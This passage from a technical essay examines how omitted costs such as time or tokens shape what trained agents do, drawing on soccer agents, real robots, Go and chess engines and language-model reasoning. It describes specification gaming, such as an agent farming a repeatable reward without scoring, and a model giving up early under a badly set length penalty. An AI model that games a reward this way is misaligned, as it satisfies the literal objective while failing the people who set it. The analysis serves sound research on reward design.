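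A larger penalty for failure helps, but it also makes scoring matter more relative to time. If the penalty for a ball out of play is F, the difference between scoring and missing becomes 1 + F, and Helios overtakes the 2015 agent only when c exceeds 0.00106 × (1 + F). A beginner with no chance of scoring gives up once 500c exceeds F. At F = 1 these limits are 0.0021 and 0.0020, so no value of c meets both conditions. At F = 2 they are 0.0032 and 0.0040, so setting c to 0.0035 would favour the faster agent without teaching a beginner to give up. As with a discounted penalty for missing, an attacker with poor chances may then run down the clock instead of shooting.

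The larger penalty works only if the agent doesn't also incur F when it runs out of time. If it does, the condition becomes cn > q(F + G), and an agent with no chance of success gains by failing early however large F is, because it will incur F either way.

A simpler remedy is to penalize a failed attempt for all the steps it had left. A miss at step 20 then receives the same total penalty as one at step 500, so the agent gains nothing by failing early. Discounting the reward for success also avoids the problem, provided no reward is negative, because continuing can then never be worth less than zero.

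The time penalty made Xie and colleagues' robot faster once it had learned the task. On a route shown in their paper, the policy trained with the constant penalty took 43 steps, or 8.6 seconds, and one trained with a shaped reward for getting closer to the target took 53 steps. The shaped-reward policy slowed down to pass close to an obstacle, while the constant-penalty policy took a wider path at full speed.

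Heavy penalties can also disrupt learning when the agent has no way to escape them. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target in 60-step episodes. The arm lost 1 point for each step the object was away from the target, and in some runs it lost extra points at random steps. Moderate extra penalties raised the success rate, but larger ones lowered it. An extra penalty of 5 worked best when it applied to about half the steps.

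On average, those extra penalties only multiply the original one. Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, so the arm's best tradeoff between time and success should have stayed the same. The differences must have come from how the algorithm learned, or from chance, since Vargas and colleagues used a single training seed for all their settings. A designer who raises a step penalty and sees success fall therefore can't assume that the agent is trading reliability for speed.

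### Real robots trained to finish sooner

Training on physical robots has produced large gains in both speed and reliability. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which a person briefly takes over when the robot goes wrong. The robot learns from these corrections, from 20 to 30 demonstrations and from its own attempts. A program that checks camera images rewards it only for completing the task, though some tasks add a small penalty for moving the gripper. The only incentive to finish quickly is the discount, which makes later rewards worth less.

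The researchers compared HIL-SERL with policies that imitate people. In most tasks, these policies had a similar number of human corrections to HIL-SERL and the same number of practice episodes. Each cell below gives the success rate and time per attempt, with 100 trials per task.

| Task | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29%, 8.3 s | 100%, 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable into place | 95%, 7.2 s | 100%, 4.2 s |
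| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | 35%, 8.9 s | 100%, 2.4 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 79%, 16.1 s | 100%, 13.6 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46%, 3.9 s | 100%, 3.8 s |
| Average over all tasks | 49.7%, 9.6 s | 100%, 5.4 s |

Training took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks. The cable result is the most useful for judging speed, because imitation already succeeded 95% of the time. HIL-SERL still cut the time by 3 seconds, so the robot didn't need the slower pace to be reliable.

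The researchers attribute the shorter times to the discount. That is plausible, but they report no run with a different γ. The comparison also changes the whole training method, and a robot trained by imitation copies its teachers' hesitations whatever the discount. In separate tests on three tasks, the robot never succeeded when it trained without demonstrations or corrections, and a discount can't make an agent faster at a task it has never completed.

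The company Physical Intelligence put time directly into the reward. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a two-armed robot received −1 for every step, 0 at the moment of success and −C for a failure, where C is a large constant. The rewards were not discounted. This is the finite-penalty objective from planning. The paper doesn't give the value of C. The robot acts 50 times a second, so a 200-second limit is 10,000 steps. If C were also 10,000, raising the success rate by one percentage point would make up for 100 extra steps, or 2 seconds.

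Training alternates between practice and learning:

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with a person correcting it, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a very low value for attempts that fail.
3. The network's predictions show which actions left the robot better off than expected, for example by bringing it closer to finishing. Training labels these actions positive and the rest negative, and counts all human corrections as positive.
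4. The policy learns from all the actions with their labels attached. When the robot works on its own, the policy receives the positive label as an input, which steers it towards the better actions.

Practice on the robot roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled throughput for espresso making and varied laundry, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of each task.

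The result for folding T-shirts and shorts is better evidence about speed. The robot practised in two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, and completed 50% more items per hour by the end. The success rate was already above 90% after the first round, so most of the second round's gain came from working faster. In box assembly, successes per hour first fell and then doubled after the second round. Most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so getting even faster would probably raise the success rate too.

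Amin and colleagues also trained the laundry policy on the same data with an older algorithm, advantage-weighted regression. The resulting policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. As with the soccer agents, the learning algorithm affected speed even when the reward penalized time.

*Res-HIL* (2026) reports a more recent comparison with HIL-SERL on five tasks. Res-HIL uses human guidance to learn corrections to an existing policy. With the same training budget, it succeeded 100% of the time on the easiest task, putting a peg in a hole, compared with 90% for HIL-SERL. On one of two cable tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 0% for HIL-SERL.

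HIL-SERL was nevertheless the fastest method on the three insertion tasks, at 2.04 to 2.65 seconds per success. With more training, its success rates on those tasks reached 100%, 94% and 84%. Its quickest time came on the task with the 84% rate, which required the robot to insert the part edge first; some attempts counted as failures because it didn't. HIL-SERL never solved either cable task, so its times cover only the three easier tasks.

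## What slowness says about the stated objective

A slow agent that always scores may be what its designers wanted. It may also be slow because the reward left out speed, even though the designers valued it, or because the agent learned badly. Designers who wanted speed may need a different reward, but changing it won't help much if the training method is at fault.

### Three readings of the 2015 agent

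Hausknecht and Stone considered the task solved and the extra time reasonable. The task supports this view because, with no opponent on the field, a goal at step 108 is as good as one at step 72, and both come long before the 500-step limit.

Other parts of their paper suggest that they cared about speed too. They tested every agent on "how quickly and reliably it can score", and time to goal was one of the benchmark's two standard measures. They also regarded winning full matches as the true reward, and a slow attacker loses the ball in a match. They would presumably have preferred the faster of two agents that never missed, though none of this shows that they would have given up goals for speed.

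The slowness may also have almost nothing to do with the objective. Xiong and colleagues used the same reward formula to train an agent that scored 99.7% of the time in 78.1 steps. If the discount factor was 0.99, the 2015 agents would have earned more discounted reward by playing faster, so they had not fully optimized the objective they already had.

These readings are compatible. The designers probably wanted some speed and left it out of the reward, but that omission probably explains little of the delay, since a better learner removed most of the delay with the same reward. The omission could matter more for a stronger learner, which would be more likely to find any way to score more often by taking longer.

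### What optimisation does to an omitted cost

If an agent can earn more reward by using up something the reward doesn't count, training will tend to make it do so. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this idea in a theorem about a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective.

In their model, the person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. The robot's objective, called a *proxy*, counts only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

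If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute, and score higher on the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

That result alone needn't be bad for the person, who might care very little about the omitted attribute. The main theorem therefore concerns total utility. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. This is guaranteed exactly when, for every utility level, the possible states that are at least that good form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because each further gain in a counted attribute is worth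 less while the losses elsewhere continue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are invented, and the robot shifts resources evenly:

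| Stage | Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, so an early check would not reveal a problem. Halfway through, true utility reaches the highest level the system can achieve, and then it falls.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this problem to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for someone whose actions are hard to observe, and to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it.

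### Whether soccer fits the model

If the two attributes are reliability and speed, a goal-only reward with no discount is an incomplete proxy of the kind the theorem describes, because it includes reliability but omits speed. The theorem applies only if the attributes also compete, so an agent must be able to become more accurate by taking more time.

An agent that scores on an empty goal 99.7% of the time in 78 steps can raise its scoring rate by at most 0.3 percentage points by slowing down. The argument fits the task with a goalkeeper better, because the earlier comparison between SARSA and the simple hand-coded rule gives more reason to think that waiting helps there.

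The model also predicts that if slower play always improved accuracy a little, a well-trained agent with no discount would use nearly all of the 500 steps. The 2015 agents averaged between 105 and 119. Further training should also make an agent slower, but Xiong and colleagues' agents became faster late in training.

The discount factor is one possible explanation for the slowness. With γ below 1, the objective does count time, though perhaps not at the rate the designers would have chosen. The theorem covers objectives that omit an attribute. An objective that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly will produce a poor compromise, but it won't necessarily push any attribute to its minimum.

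The main theorem requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough to do serious harm. In this task, the time limit also restricts how much harm slowness can do, because the slowest possible goal takes 50 seconds of simulated time.

Another mismatch is that most of the 2015 agents' extra steps seem to have gained them nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that may ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in a counted one. A person can be sure of avoiding a loss from such a robot only by switching it off at once. To get a more useful result, they assume an *efficient* robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so frees resources for a counted one. An attacker that runs sideways at the ball isn't efficient in this sense.

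When the reward doesn't account for time, an agent may take more steps because they help it score reliably, or because nothing discourages it from wasting them. The difference matters when trying to make the agent faster, because only wasted steps can be removed without causing more misses.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The soccer equivalent would be to accept only policies that score at least as fast as Helios. This is easy with one known omission, but much harder when designers don't know everything they have left out.

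The other remedy is to revise the objective during training. At each revision, the person chooses a proxy that rewards the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an efficient robot makes only small changes before the next revision, improving the proxy will improve the person's true utility. The designer of a soccer agent might reward goals alone until the agent rarely misses, and then start to reward speed.

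### Slow goals and specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of its examples is a student who gets a good mark by copying someone else's homework, without learning anything.

A small change to the 2015 reward could have produced something similar. Hausknecht and Stone's formula gives a reward of 1 only the first time in an episode that the agent comes within kicking range. If it gave 1 every time, an agent could step away from the ball and back every ten steps, earn about 50 over a full episode with no discount, and never score. A quick goal would earn at most 11.

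*Curious Exploration and Return-based Memory Restoration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a hand-crafted reward may compromise the goal that people care about. Designers take this risk because an agent may learn nothing if it is rewarded only for achieving the goal.

Scoring slowly is a much milder problem than circling the ball for points. The agent still puts the ball in the net, as the designers wanted, and only takes more time than they might have liked. The stated objective didn't specify how much each step should count. The delay is also easy to see and correct, since the simulator counts every step and the designers can retrain the agent with a step penalty.

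The problem would be more serious if the delay defeated the purpose of the task, as it does when a robot has to pick bags off a moving belt. In that task, the problem would show up in the success rate. Side effects that don't change the success rate and that nobody records, such as wear on a robot's joints, are harder to catch.

### Go and chess programs in won positions

In May 2017 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that the program always tries to maximise its probability of winning, not the size of its lead.

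A program trained this way can lose points for two reasons. It may give some up to make a win safer. Or the win may already be safe, in which case the objective doesn't penalize a move that loses two points. The half-point result doesn't show which happened.

The margin makes no difference to who wins, but it matters to people who use a program to study the game. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, therefore gave the program KataGo a reason to care about points. KataGo's search maximises the expected value of

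sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final lead in points, and sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the lead that the network expects at the start of the search. Wu set the weight c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

On a full-size board with c = 0.4, a final lead five points better than expected adds about 0.066. Winning instead of losing adds 2, so those five points are worth about 3 percentage points of winning probability. The score term stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so no margin can make up for a guaranteed loss. This resembles the GUBS criterion from automated planning, which also limits how much success a program can trade for a lower cost.

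The curve is steepest near the expected lead and flattens on both sides. Wu chose this shape so KataGo would pick up likely points without pursuing large, improbable gains. KataGo still became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program, after 19 days of training. Many other changes contributed to that, but rewarding the score margin evidently didn't prevent strong play.

Chess has no margin of victory, but a program trained only to win may take more moves than it needs. In May 2020 Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess engine OliThink, posted an example in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018). Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing itself, beat the leading engine Stockfish in a game that Brausch considered won from move 40, but it didn't deliver checkmate until move 192.

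Late in that game, Leela promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen, then moved the rook away from the knight it was defending. Stockfish took the knight on move 143, which left a king and rook against a lone king. That ending takes at most 16 moves with best play. Leela took 49, finishing just before the fifty-move rule would have allowed a draw. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

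Brausch noticed that Leela played purposefully only when a draw under the fifty-move rule was near. Like the 500-step limit in soccer, the rule discourages delay only when the limit is close. The extra moves were waste, because giving away a knight doesn't make a won ending safer.

That same month, Lc0 (2020), the project that develops Leela, announced a possible remedy, a network output that predicts how much of the game is left. *Road to Perfection* (Haque et al., 2021) describes this quantity as the number of plies remaining, where a ply is one player's move. The developers hoped that Leela would use the prediction to win in fewer moves and do less "shuffling".

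The default settings in Lc0's *Engine parameters* put winning first. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and takes the length of the game into account only when a rating is above 0.80 or below −0.80. In a winning position, the bonus for a shorter game is at most 0.03, which is worth 1.5 percentage points of winning probability if draws are ignored.

### Longer reasoning in language models

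Developers often train language models on problems with answers that a program can check, and reward only a correct final answer. The model first writes out its reasoning in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes time and computing power, but the reward doesn't depend on how many the model uses. Longer reasoning can help with a hard problem, so some of the length may be useful.

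*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several ways of shortening a small model's reasoning. The table gives averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. "Step rewards" are given for individual reasoning steps, in addition to the final answer.

| Further training | Accuracy | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 9,988 |
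| Final answer, penalty on total length | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Final answer and step rewards, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same, with an adaptive penalty on steps | 46.5% | 4,367 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty on steps | 42.7% | 2,930 |

The penalty on total length nearly halved the length of the reasoning without changing average accuracy, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 83.4% to 79.5%. This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of further training, which might have raised accuracy without the penalty.

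The last three rows are a fairer test, because only the penalty changes. The adaptive penalty removed a third of the tokens with no loss of accuracy, so those tokens weren't necessary. The fixed penalty removed more than half and lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. The drop was 2 points on MATH-500 and 7 on problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. The AIME has few problems, so the second figure is rough, but we would expect this pattern if hard problems need longer reasoning.

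The original model learned to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, so it may have copied unnecessary length, as robots copy their operators' hesitations. The length of its reasoning therefore doesn't reliably show what a reward for correct answers produces.

A badly chosen penalty can do far more damage. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for every token. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, its answers shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

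This result follows from the size of the penalty, although *Selective Latent Thinking* presents it as a reason why penalising length isn't enough. At 0.005 per token, a percentage point of accuracy offsets only two tokens. Training with the penalty raised the average reward on these problems from about 0.15 (0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4) to about 0.21 (0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4), even though accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. A smaller penalty might have shortened the answers with much less loss of accuracy, so this one setting is weak evidence about length penalties in general.

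That reward also charged for length when the answer was wrong. On a problem that the model had little chance of solving, it did best to write almost nothing, much as a soccer agent with a step penalty may do best to kick the ball out of play. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common formula without this fault:

reward = 1 − λ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

As long as λ is small enough to keep the reward for a correct answer positive, the model gains nothing by giving up. *Think Dense, Not Long* cites Su and Cardie (2025) and Arora and Zanette (2025) for this approach, but reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance. One of the two causes it gives is a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem, since a single λ penalizes the problems that need the most reasoning most heavily.

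### Measuring what the reward leaves out

Hausknecht and Stone reported the 108.0 steps their agent took to score as well as its 100% scoring rate, and later researchers could question the delay only because both figures were available. Evaluators can also list what else each attempt uses up, such as time, energy, tokens or a person's attention, and check which of these the reward, the discount factor or the time limit already accounts for.

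The figures should cover failed attempts too, since a language model that writes 20,000 tokens before giving a wrong answer has still used them.

Measuring how often the agent scores and how long it takes at several points in training also helps. If both rise, the agent may be scoring more reliably by taking extra time, which the reward omits, and the evaluator should ask whether the latest gains were worth it. If the time keeps falling while the success rate holds steady, the agent was probably wasting time earlier and may still be wasting some.

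A single finished agent provides less evidence, but the evaluator can compare its scoring time with that of the fastest known agent that succeeds about as often. For the 2015 winner, that agent is Xiong and colleagues' best one rather than Helios, which misses more often.
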